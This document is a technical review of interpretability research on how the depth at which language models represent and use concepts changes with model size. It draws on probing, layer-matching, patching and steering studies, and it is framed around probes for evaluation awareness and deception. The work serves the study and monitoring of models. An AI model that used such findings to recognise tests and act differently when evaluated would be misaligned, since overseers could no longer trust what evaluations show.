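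| Raja and Vats | Type of task | distilgpt2, gpt2, gpt2-medium | Peak layer | Near the top in all three | None |
| Bogdan | Relations between two items | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Peak layers | 0.29–0.43 in the small model; 0.15–0.20 and 0.31–0.41 in the large | Changed shape |
| Roy and colleagues | Whether the coming answer is wrong | GPT-2 117M–1.5B, Pythia 160M–6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B | Best layer | 0.09 to 0.59 in GPT-2; 0.45, 0.00, 0.47 and 0.25 in Pythia | Later in GPT-2, irregular in Pythia |
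| Kumar | Instructed deception | Gemma 3 1B–27B | Bootstrap peak | 0.50, 0.18, 0.65 and 0.42, with very wide intervals | Cannot be determined |

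## Do larger models run the same sequence of representations over more layers?

Results for single concepts depend on the dataset and the probe. Several studies avoid this dependence by comparing the full residual stream at each layer of one model with that at each layer of another. If a larger model goes through the same sequence of representations as a smaller one, each layer of the smaller model should have a counterpart in the larger one. The positions of those counterparts show how the sequence is spread across the larger model's layers.

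These studies mostly agree that representations appear in the same order across model sizes. The evidence that the sequence stretches in proportion to the number of layers is weaker. In some models, the early representations seem to stay at the same layer numbers, with most of the extra layers added in the middle of the network.

### Linear maps between two Qwen models

Csordás and colleagues asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more layers. They compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 14B model, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map f that predicts the larger model's residual stream at layer l from the smaller model's at layer m. That makes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps. The score is the relative prediction error:

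error(m, l) = ‖h_l(14B) − f(h_m(1.5B))‖ / ‖h_l(14B)‖

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and always predicting a vector of zeros gives an error of 1. The two models have to share a tokenizer, so that their activations refer to the same tokens. They should also be trained independently, because a small model trained to imitate the large one might match it for that reason alone.

Csordás and colleagues plotted the errors as a grid and found the lowest ones along the diagonal, where the two layers have the same relative depth. They conclude that the 14B model is more likely a stretched version of the 1.5B model than one that does entirely new computation.

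A diagonal in a heat map can hide moderate departures from proportion. The table shows which layer of the 14B model should match a given layer of the 1.5B model under three hypotheses. Under the third, the first six layers of one model match the first six of the other, the last six match the last six, and only the middle stretches.

| Layer in 1.5B | Same layer number | Proportional stretching | Only the middle stretches |
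|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 10.3 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| 22 | 22 | 37.7 | 42 |
| 28 | 28 | 48 | 48 |

The diagonal is good evidence against every layer matching the layer with the same number in the other model, since that would leave the top 20 layers of the 14B model without a counterpart. It is much weaker evidence that layers match in strict proportion to depth, because the last two columns never differ by more than about four layers. The evidence also comes from a single pair of models.

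### Shared nearest neighbours

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared many more models: 24 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). They tested whether two layers place the same texts close together, rather than fitting maps.

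They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the activation at the last token after every layer. For each text x, they found the k = 10 other texts whose activations were closest by cosine distance. If U_k(x, f) is this set of neighbours at layer f of one model, and U_k(x, g) is the set at layer g of another, the similarity of the two layers is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

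M_k(f, g) = Σ |U_k(x, f) ∩ U_k(x, g)| / (k·|D|)

The sum runs over all the texts in the dataset D. This measure is called mutual k-nearest neighbours, or mutual k-NN. It works for models of different widths because it only compares lists of texts.

Here is an example with five texts and k = 2.

| Text | Neighbours at layer f | Neighbours at layer g | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | B, C | 2 |
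| B | A, C | C, D | 1 |
| C | A, B | B, D | 1 |
| D | C, E | B, C | 1 |
| E | C, D | C, D | 2 |

The layers share 7 of 10 neighbours, so their similarity is 0.7. Random lists would score 0.5 with five texts, but about 0.005 with 2,048 texts and k = 10.

One of the paper's examples is an article about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B share seven of the article's ten neighbours, and layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model share six. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model share none, so obvious similarity between texts doesn't fully explain the overlap between the models.

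Layers 30 and 40 are at almost the same relative depth in their respective models (0.94 and 0.95), but layers 10 and 20 are at 0.31 and 0.48. Wolfram and Schein chose these layers as an illustration, and each may match some other layer better. Still, they show that two layers can agree closely without being at the same relative depth.

#### What the significance test covers

Scoring every layer of one model against every layer of another gives a grid called an affinity matrix. Wolfram and Schein found higher similarity near the diagonal for every pair of models. To test this, they had to define "near the diagonal" for grids that aren't square. For models with n and m layers, where n is at least m, they included every pair of layers (i, j) with

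j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

They then compared the average similarity inside this band with the average outside it. A t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair of models. But neighbouring cells in the grid are not independent, so they also used a bootstrap that shuffles blocks of 5 × 5 cells, which keeps local similarities but destroys the diagonal. The largest p-value from the bootstrap was 0.005.

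The test shows that layers tend to correspond in order, but it can't show that they correspond in proportion. Along the band's lower edge, i = j, paired layers have the same number in both models. Along its upper edge, they are the same distance from the last layer. Proportional stretching lies between the two edges, so all three patterns would pass. For Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, which have 80 and 32 layers, the band contains 61% of the grid.

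The evidence for proportion comes from plots of the best-matching layers, which Wolfram and Schein say are close to the same relative depth in every pair of models. But their description of 80-layer Llama 70B and 32-layer Mistral 7B suggests a mixed pattern. The early layers correspond almost one to one, which they say generally holds for the first 15 to 20 layers. If layer 15 matches layer 15, its relative depth is 0.47 in Mistral 7B and 0.19 in Llama 70B. The middle layers of the larger model are compressed into a few layers of the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers may do more abstract and optional work that a small model can compress.

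The pattern also depends on the input text. With web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B matched at all depths, but with prompts that test instruction following, their later layers were much less similar. This matters for evaluation awareness because test prompts are closer to instructions than to news articles.

### Stages and their boundaries

Another way to compare sizes is to divide the network into stages and see where each begins. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, but removing the first layer was catastrophic at every size. Combining these results with other measurements on 16 models from five families, they proposed four stages:

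- In detokenization, the model combines word fragments and nearby words into units such as names.
- In feature engineering, it builds up features of those units from their context. Probes for which sense of a word is meant do best in these middle layers.
- In prediction ensembling, many neurons push towards particular next tokens.
- In residual sharpening, other neurons suppress unlikely tokens and remove features that are no longer needed.

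The neurons that promote particular tokens begin to appear around the midpoint in all 16 models, and are densest at about 85% of the depth. The models have between 12 and 48 layers, so this stage starts anywhere from roughly layer 6 to layer 24, not at a fixed layer number. But Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate, and "around the midpoint" could describe a start at either 45% or 55% of the depth.

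Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, estimated phase boundaries for each model. They trained a linear correction at every layer so that the model's own output matrix could decode the next token from the residual stream. They then measured how similar the main directions of this correction were between neighbouring layers. This similarity rises, levels off and falls, which gives two boundaries and three phases. In their account, the model gathers candidate tokens in the first phase, narrows them down in the second and writes the chosen one in the third.

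They did this for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and fitted lines to the results. The table shows how many layers each boundary moves, or each phase grows, when the model gains one layer. The last column shows what these values would be if each phase always took up its average share of the network.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 | OLMo 2 | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boundary | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
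| Second boundary | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Length of the middle phase | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Length of the last phase | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the first and last phases stay nearly constant while the middle one grows. This fits Qwen2.5 well. From 28 to 48 layers, its first boundary would move by only two layers and its second by all 20 added layers. In OLMo 2, however, the first phase grows slightly faster than total depth, the middle phase grows almost exactly in proportion to it, and only the last phase clearly grows more slowly. This difference between the families may not be real, because the lines are based on a handful of models per family and the boundaries vary by one to three layers depending on a setting of the method.

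*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) used a different measure, how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a tree. It also found most of the visible effect of size toward the ends of the network, in the first few layers and at the end of a long middle plateau. Size alone was a weak predictor of this resemblance, and the direction of its effect changed with the kind of text.

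### Brain recordings as an outside yardstick

All these studies compare models with other models. Neuroscientists have instead compared models with the human brain, using a layer's activations to predict brain activity in people who hear or read the same text. Each model's peak is the layer that predicts best, and every model is tested against the same brain activity.

*Scale matters* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients as they listened to a story. Larger models predicted the recordings better, and the layer that predicted them best tended to come earlier relative to the model's total depth. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (Raugel and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models with brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook. Early layers matched early brain responses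 best, and deeper layers matched later ones. How clearly this order emerged depended on the model's size and how much context it received.

An earlier relative peak is hard to reconcile with strict proportional stretching. It fits the idea that early layers do the same work at the same layer number in deeper models, since the features that best predict brain activity could then be complete after a smaller fraction of the network. But brain recordings reflect many features at once, so the peak might shift because a larger model represents some of them better, even if none has moved to a different layer. Wider models also give the regression more dimensions to predict from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes attempts to test whether this inflates the match with the brain. It also cites a finding that extra width can make predictions of brain activity worse if the model's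 own performance doesn't improve.

Small models may also give noisier comparisons. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) found that, in Pythia, one link between a layer's geometry and its match with the brain was consistently detectable only in larger models.

### The Qwen pair that matches and doesn't match

The two models in the linear-map experiment also have the largest difference in the depth at which evaluation-awareness probes peak. Manek's probe peaked at layer 27 of Qwen2.5 1.5B (relative depth 0.96) and layer 1 of the 14B model (0.021). On the diagonal, where layers match by relative depth, layer 27 of the smaller model corresponds to about layer 46 of the larger one.

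Both results can be correct, because a concept can be easy to read from an activation while making up a tiny part of it. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and a concept shifts the mean by +1 or −1 along one of them. The two classes are then two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, but the concept accounts for only about 1 part in 1,000 of the total squared length. Suppose also that a linear map captures the concept perfectly and has a relative error of 0.500. If it missed the concept entirely, the error would rise to 0.501, a difference too small to see in a heat map. At an AUROC of 0.75, close to Manek's scores, the concept's share is about a quarter as large.

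If the maps were perfect, the conflict would be real. Suppose h_l = F·h_m + b exactly, and let w be a probe direction in the larger model. Its score can be rewritten as

w·h_l = (Fᵀw)·h_m + w·b

The last term is the same for every prompt, so Fᵀw is a probe on the smaller model with the same AUROC. Any concept readable at layer l of the 14B model would then be equally readable at layer m of the 1.5B model. A concept can be more readable in the 14B model only to the extent that the map has errors, but a map with a small average error can still miss a faint concept.

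Comparing nearest neighbours has a similar limitation. In the climbing example, many of the texts that the Llama and Gemma layers placed close together ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein suggest that mentions of Twitter may dominate the activations at those layers. Two models could therefore have similar nearest neighbours because both represent mentions of Twitter, even if they differ in how they represent whether a prompt is a test.

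Broad similarity can also hide differences in detail. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how well the distances between texts in one model correlate with those in another. Over all texts, the correlation was about 0.53. Among only the closest texts, in neighbourhoods containing 0.5% of the dataset, it was about 0.10. (Part of this drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to be lower when the distances have a narrow range.)

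Faint directions can still matter to the model. The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final activation along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least. In all ten models, these changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. This happens because a prediction often depends on a small difference between two likely tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A comparison based on overall distance gives such a difference very little weight. The experiment covers only the final activation, but the same could be true of a concept in the middle of the network.

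The jump may also be an artefact of reporting only the peak, since a small fall in a late signal can shift the peak to an early signal of similar height. Manek's best AUROCs in the two models, 0.791 and 0.754, are close enough for this to have happened. This would be compatible with the diagonal even if the maps are very accurate. It is also the simpler explanation, because it doesn't require a concept to move against the order the rest of the activation follows.

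The complete depth profiles would distinguish between these explanations. If the 14B model still has an AUROC of about 0.74 near layer 46, the late signal is where the diagonal predicts. If the AUROC there is close to 0.5 and the 1.5B model has no early signal, the concept has moved relative to the rest of the activation.

### Width or layer count?

The Pythia models help separate the effects of width and layer count. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models both have 32, as Lad and colleagues list, so only width changes substantially within each pair. The 1B model has the same width as the 1.4B model, 2,048 dimensions, but only 16 layers, so comparing these two isolates layer count. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) left the 1B model out of its comparisons by size partly because its layer count breaks the trend, which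 is why it is useful here. The models have also seen the same number of tokens at the same training step.

Henry's results for these models don't show a consistent effect of width. The shallowest site moves later by 0.135 of the network's depth from 410M to 1.4B, but earlier by 0.136 from 2.8B to 6.9B. From 1B to 1.4B, where the layer count rises by half, the site stays at nearly the same relative depth (0.588 and 0.559), as expected if the sequence stretches in proportion to depth. But the first two shifts are only about three or four layers, and Henry's sites could move that far within one model when the sample of passages changed.

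Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B have the same number of layers, but their evaluation-awareness peaks differ. Width could also explain this difference, but so could the instability of the peak.

An earlier version of Xu's paper, titled *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, claimed that width changes the geometry of late layers. It tested whether distances between activations reflect the directions that the output matrix reads more than random directions. Across seven Pythia models and three from other families, distances in the intermediate layers did. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even as the models' predictions improved, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Xu attributed the loss to a few dominant directions that drifted away from what the output matrix reads.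 Removing these directions restored the alignment, so the predictive structure was still present but masked.

Layer count can't explain this split. The 410M and 1.4B models fall on opposite sides of it, although both have 24 layers, and the 1B model keeps its alignment with only 16. Parameter count could still explain it, because all the wide models also have more parameters. The result also needs replication, since the paper was rewritten in November 2026 with a new title and an abstract that no longer mentions the effect of scale. If the result holds, a concept in a small model's late layers could be hard to find with distance-based measures but still readable with a linear probe.

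A cleaner test would be to train models with the same number of parameters but different shapes. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of Depth and Width on Transformer Language Model Generalization*, with three groups of models at 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each group, the models with more layers were narrower. Deeper models generalised better to new combinations of familiar elements, but the benefit of each additional layer shrank quickly. The study measured performance, so it doesn't show where the models encode concepts. Probing every layer of models like these would show whether shape alone can change where a concept is encoded.

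### Three ways that size could move a concept

#### More room in a wider stream

Models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap adds noise to a probe's score because unrelated features contribute to it. If the directions are roughly random, each unrelated feature adds noise with a variance proportional to 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. Doubling the width would halve that variance and multiply the separation between classes, relative to the noise, by √2, so an AUROC of 0.76 would become 0.84. This assumes that other features are the main source of noise and that the wider model doesn't use the extra room for more features.

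If this is the main effect of width, the separation should rise by about the same factor at every layer, leaving the peak where it is. Width could also let a model keep a concept for longer before overwriting it, in which case the curve would fall more slowly after the peak. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of the models they studied work largely independently of each other. The information those layers need must therefore already be in the residual stream at the same time, which is a reason to expect that space there is scarce.

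#### Earlier assembly of word meaning

A model can't represent the meaning of a word until it has combined the word's fragments. If larger models did this sooner, everything that depends on word meaning could move earlier. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace how Llama 2 7B combines fragments of English words, and located the process at layer 1. There, attention carries information from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last fragment's embedding.

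If a 7B model already assembles words from their tokens at layer 1, a larger one can't do it much sooner. Earlier assembly could therefore move a concept by a layer or two at most, which can't explain a jump across almost the entire network. It does predict that concepts close to word meaning stay at low layer numbers, so their relative depth falls as models get deeper. Any shift it causes should be larger for words split into several tokens than for single-token words.

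#### Extra layers that only refine the prediction

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later computations and predictions. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations of later layers and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. Yet these layers were as important as the earlier ones for predicting the next token. They seem to make small, separate adjustments to a prediction already forming. Harder problems also didn't use more of the network, since the average depth of the layers that mattered was the same for easy and difficult maths questions, and for questions that needed more or fewer steps.

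If larger models use most of their additional layers for such adjustments, a concept completed before the adjustments begin would keep its layer number, and its relative depth would fall. This only happens if the share of layers devoted to adjustments grows with model size. If the adjustments always occupy the second half of the network, the concept keeps its relative depth.

Evidence is mixed on whether each phase takes up a constant share of the layers as models grow. Lad and colleagues found that the shift towards prediction starts near the midpoint regardless of layer count, which suggests a constant share. But in the Qwen2.5 models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the larger models' extra layers go almost entirely to the phase that narrows down candidate tokens. If the first and last phases each take up six layers in the 28-layer model, this phase would grow from about 57% of that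 model to 70% of the 48-layer one. Concepts that are complete by the end of the first phase would then appear at a shallower relative depth in larger models, while those that form in the middle of the network would stay at about the same relative depth.

The table gives the predictions for pairs of models that differ in only one respect.

| Mechanism | Wider, same number of layers | More layers, same width |
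|---|---|---|
| More room in the stream | Stronger at every layer, same peak | No change in strength |
| Earlier assembly of words | At most a layer or two earlier | Same layer number for word-level concepts, so lower relative depth |
| More layers for refinement | No change | Same layer number for any concept completed before the added layers |

The Pythia suite includes the models needed for both columns. Measuring complete depth profiles for a few concepts in the 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B models would take little compute and could test all three mechanisms, provided the concepts include both word-level properties and relations that form in the middle layers.

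## Does the layer where a model uses a concept move with its size?

Only interventions can show where a model uses a concept, and few studies have intervened on several sizes of the same model. Most of these studies find that interventions work at about the same relative depth regardless of size, although the best layers for steering come somewhat earlier in larger models.

### The best layer to read may not be the best layer to change

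A probe can detect a concept at layers where steering does not change the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the output. According to the paper, steering works only where the concept lines up with the directions that the model's output matrix uses.

A model can also use a concept before the layer where it is easiest to read. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) studies how a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, probes were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and became much weaker from layer 23 onwards. One possible reason is that the model has largely settled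 its choice by then, so the choice is easy to read in later layers but hard to change.

The exact size of this gap means little, because probe curves are often flat near the top. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across the tested layers from three-eighths of the depth onward.

### An activation-patching experiment, step by step

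*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save every activation and record the probability of the correct answer, which averages 27.0%.
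2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The average probability falls to 8.5%.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. They repeat the third step for every token and layer.

The result for each position can be expressed as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

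recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Restoring the activation at the subject's last token worked best at layer 15, where it raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. The noise had lowered the probability by 18.6 points, so recovery was about 0.47. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make recovery about 0.35.) The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that recovery can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because an intervention can lower the probability further or raise it above its original value.

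Restoring activations had strong effects in two regions, the middle layers at the subject's last token and the last layers at the end of the prompt. The second effect is partly true by construction, since the model makes its prediction from the last token's final activation, and restoring that gives full recovery. The transfer between the two regions is more informative. Attention has to copy the fact from the subject to the end of the prompt, where its effect in GPT-2 XL was strongest around layer 32. Once the copying is complete, restoring the subject token no longer helps.

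We can use this transfer to compare two model sizes. Suppose recovery falls at the subject token and rises at the last token around layer 12 of a 24-layer model. In a 48-layer model, proportional stretching predicts a transfer around layer 24. A transfer around layer 12 or 18 would mean that the use of the fact has moved from a relative depth of 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.38. Both the fall and the rise should shift in the same direction, and by more than they shift when the prompts are resampled.

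Strength can still distort the comparison. If a more confident model needs only part of the signal to give the right answer, its recovery curve will be wider at both ends. This problem is smaller if we measure the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one before the model converts scores to probabilities.

The number of layers restored at once matters too. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module usually had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored that module's output in ten layers at a time. Ten layers make up 21% of a 48-layer model but 36% of a 28-layer one. A fair comparison between sizes would restore the same share of layers in each model.

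### Facts in models of different sizes

Meng and colleagues also traced facts in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion, 44 layers). MLPs at the last subject token mattered in all of them, but the peak layers differed between models. They plotted the results by layer but didn't list the peak layers or test whether they fall at the same relative depth.

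*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) revisited this question using six models of one design. Only the 36-layer Pythia-12B gave a usable trace, because the smaller models gave "Seattle" almost no probability even in the clean run. The paper therefore compared that trace with the published plots for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and concluded that the groups of layers with similar effects widen roughly in proportion to total depth. This supports stretching, but the new evidence comes from one prompt in one model.

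Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues traced where models of different sizes store facts in *Evolution of LLM Stages*, an undated student project from the Bau lab. They found that all the models do so "almost at the same relative layer depths". They also blocked attention from the subject to the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, and at every size accuracy dropped when the blocked layer was between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. The project's text gives no peak layers or error estimates, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

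Using probes, Gandikota and colleagues could read the answer in the first layers of the larger models, but only after about the halfway point in the smaller ones. When they tested whether the models were using those layers, they found that the answer affected the output 7 to 9 layers after it became readable. If this holds up, a concept can become readable much earlier in a larger model even if the model still uses it at about the same relative depth.

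A smaller comparison suggests that different steps of one task may scale differently. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. The task was to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The layer that contributed most was the 10th of 12 in GPT-2 and the 5th of 6 in DistilGPT-2 (layers 9 and 4 when counting from 0), a relative depth of 0.83 in both models.

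Two attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) in the first two layers encode the starting year, and they were important in both models. So the step near the output stayed at the same relative depth, while the step near the input stayed at the same layer number. However, the researchers looked for these heads only at their GPT-2 positions, and a model trained to imitate another may end up with the same arrangement.

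### Time preference in nine Qwen3 models

The best recent evidence from patching models of different sizes comes from Rios-Sialer and colleagues. In their 4B model, the attention output at layer 24 had the largest effect on the choice between rewards, followed by the MLPs at layers 35 and 31 and the attention output at layer 21. Several methods, including patching and probing, pointed to the upper half of the network.

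An appendix extends the patching to nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The recovery curves lined up at a relative depth of about 0.65 to 0.8, not at the same layer number. The attention effect peaked at a relative depth of around 0.6 to 0.7 in each model, but the peak was lower in larger models.

These models range from 28 to 40 layers, which is wide enough to tell the two hypotheses apart. A relative depth of 0.65 is layer 18 in the shallowest model and layer 26 in the deepest. If the concept had stayed at layer 18, its relative depth in the deepest model would have fallen to 0.45. This supports stretching fairly directly, although the evidence comes from one preprint, one model family and one financial task.

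### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues found something similar in 2023 for simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models several examples of a task and used patching to find the attention heads that carry information about which task it is. They averaged the outputs of those heads over many prompts and added the averages together:

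v_t = Σ ā_(l,j)(t)

Here ā_(l,j)(t) is the average output of head j in layer l on task t, and the sum is over the selected heads. They then added this function vector to one layer while the model processed a new prompt that contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, adding the vector at layer 26 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 8.2% to 83.8%.

Function vectors worked best when added at early to middle layers in all three Llama 2 sizes, and their effect dropped sharply at later layers. Todd and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the vector triggers computations in later layers, so it has to be added before them. The drop therefore marks roughly the last layer at which adding the vector can still make the model perform the task.

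In the 40-layer 13B model, the drop came around layers 20 to 25, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.63. In the 80-layer 70B model, it came after layer 48, a relative depth of 0.60. If the drop stayed at the same relative depth as in the 13B model, it would come between layers 40 and 50 in the 70B model, whereas if it stayed at the same layer number, it would come between layers 20 and 25. The observed layers are approximate readings from accuracy curves for about 40 tasks, but the two predicted ranges are too far apart for the imprecision to matter much.

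Relative depth is less consistent between model families. The most influential heads in GPT-NeoX lie between layers 10 and 20 of 44, earlier than in the other models tested.

### Steering sweeps

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built directions for behaviours such as sycophancy from pairs of answer letters. Nguyen and colleagues later built their evaluation-awareness probe the same way. To steer the model, Panickssery's team added each direction to the residual stream at every position after the prompt. They tried this at every layer and measured how much the answers to 50 new questions changed.

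Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) ran similar sweeps on Llama 3 in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. The last column is the layer that stretching would predict from the smaller model.

| Study | Smaller model | Best layer | Larger model | Best layer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | 13 (0.41) | Llama 2 13B, 40 layers | 14 or 15 (0.35–0.38) | 16 |
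| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, 32 layers | 15 (0.47) | Llama 3 70B, 80 layers | 29 (0.36) | 37 or 38 |

In both pairs, the best layer has a higher number in the larger model but a smaller relative depth, so its position is neither fixed nor strictly proportional to the number of layers. This would fit a network in which the early layers keep their numbers and most of the added layers come later.

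The Llama 2 difference is too small to rely on. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) cites the same 7B sweep but gives layer 15 as the best. If layer 15 is correct, the 7B and 13B models have nearly the same best layer number.

The Llama 3 difference is larger, but Hao and colleagues compared layers at only one steering strength in each direction, and the two models don't respond equally to a given strength. The intended behaviour kept increasing up to a strength of 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B, so the comparison steered the larger model relatively weakly. The same strength can also be relatively weaker at some layers than at others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering individual features failed at 92% of the depth of Gemma 2 2B, and attributed this to the much larger activations there.

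In these sweeps, the best layer depends more on model family than on size. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the best layers were at relative depths of about 0.35 to 0.52 in Llama and Mistral models, but 0.63 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5. The best layer also depends on the behaviour. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model, while for sycophancy it was 14, 14 and 19 respectively.

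Steering at a layer shows that the model's output can be influenced from there, but not that the concept normally forms there. If we add a "refuse" direction at layer 13, the later layers may respond to it even if the model normally forms that direction at layer 18 or spreads it over several layers. The best steering layer is a compromise, because the later layers must be able to use the added vector and enough computation must remain for it to affect the output. In a deeper model, either requirement could move the best steering layer without any change in where the concept forms.

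Manek's probe also comes from answer-letter pairs, so the same study is relevant to its early peaks. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in Llama 2 7B, this behavioural separation appeared abruptly at layer 10. The finding adds to the suspicion that the probe's earliest peaks mostly reflect the letters, although the study tested other behaviours in another model family.

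### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

If causal tracing finds the layer where a fact is stored, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They edited the facts with ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked.

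The tracing effect was almost unrelated to editing success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect, because average edit success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

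They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change can override that fact. They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If they are right, the finding is stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than against their account of how models recall facts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B for editing, but it also compares eight ranges of layers directly by editing 1,000 facts in each.

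The same problem is likely when comparing model sizes. The best layer for editing or steering may change with size even if the layer where the model normally uses the concept does not, and the reverse is also possible.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Intervening on one layer gives misleading results when several layers add the same signal. Suppose a behaviour appears whenever a concept's signal reaches 1 unit, and layers 10 and 20 of a small model each add 1 unit. Removing either layer's contribution leaves 1 unit, so the behaviour remains and neither layer looks necessary. Restoring either contribution in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so each layer looks sufficient.

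Now suppose a larger model adds the same 2 units across ten layers, 0.2 per layer. Removing or restoring a single layer has no effect. The concept would seem to have two locations in the small model and none in the large one, although both models use it equally.

Some results suggest this kind of spreading. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, the strongest head had an effect of about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in the 70B model, which has many more heads. The shrinking attention peak in the Qwen3 models could have the same cause.

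Single-layer patching can also fail to identify a layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), it had almost no effect at any depth in Llama 2 13B, but gave roughly full recovery at every depth in StableLM-2 1.6B. The paper notes that the Llama result could mean that the processing is distributed or that the method missed a local site, and recommends patching several consecutive layers at once.

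In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), clean activations from the first third of Qwen2.5-14B corrected 73.1% of the errors caused by altered inputs, compared with 71.1% for the middle third and 42.3% for the last third. Random patches corrected 20.5%, and each third covers a broad region of the model. Qwen2.5-7B failed the study's check on whether patching works reliably, so the two sizes can't be compared.

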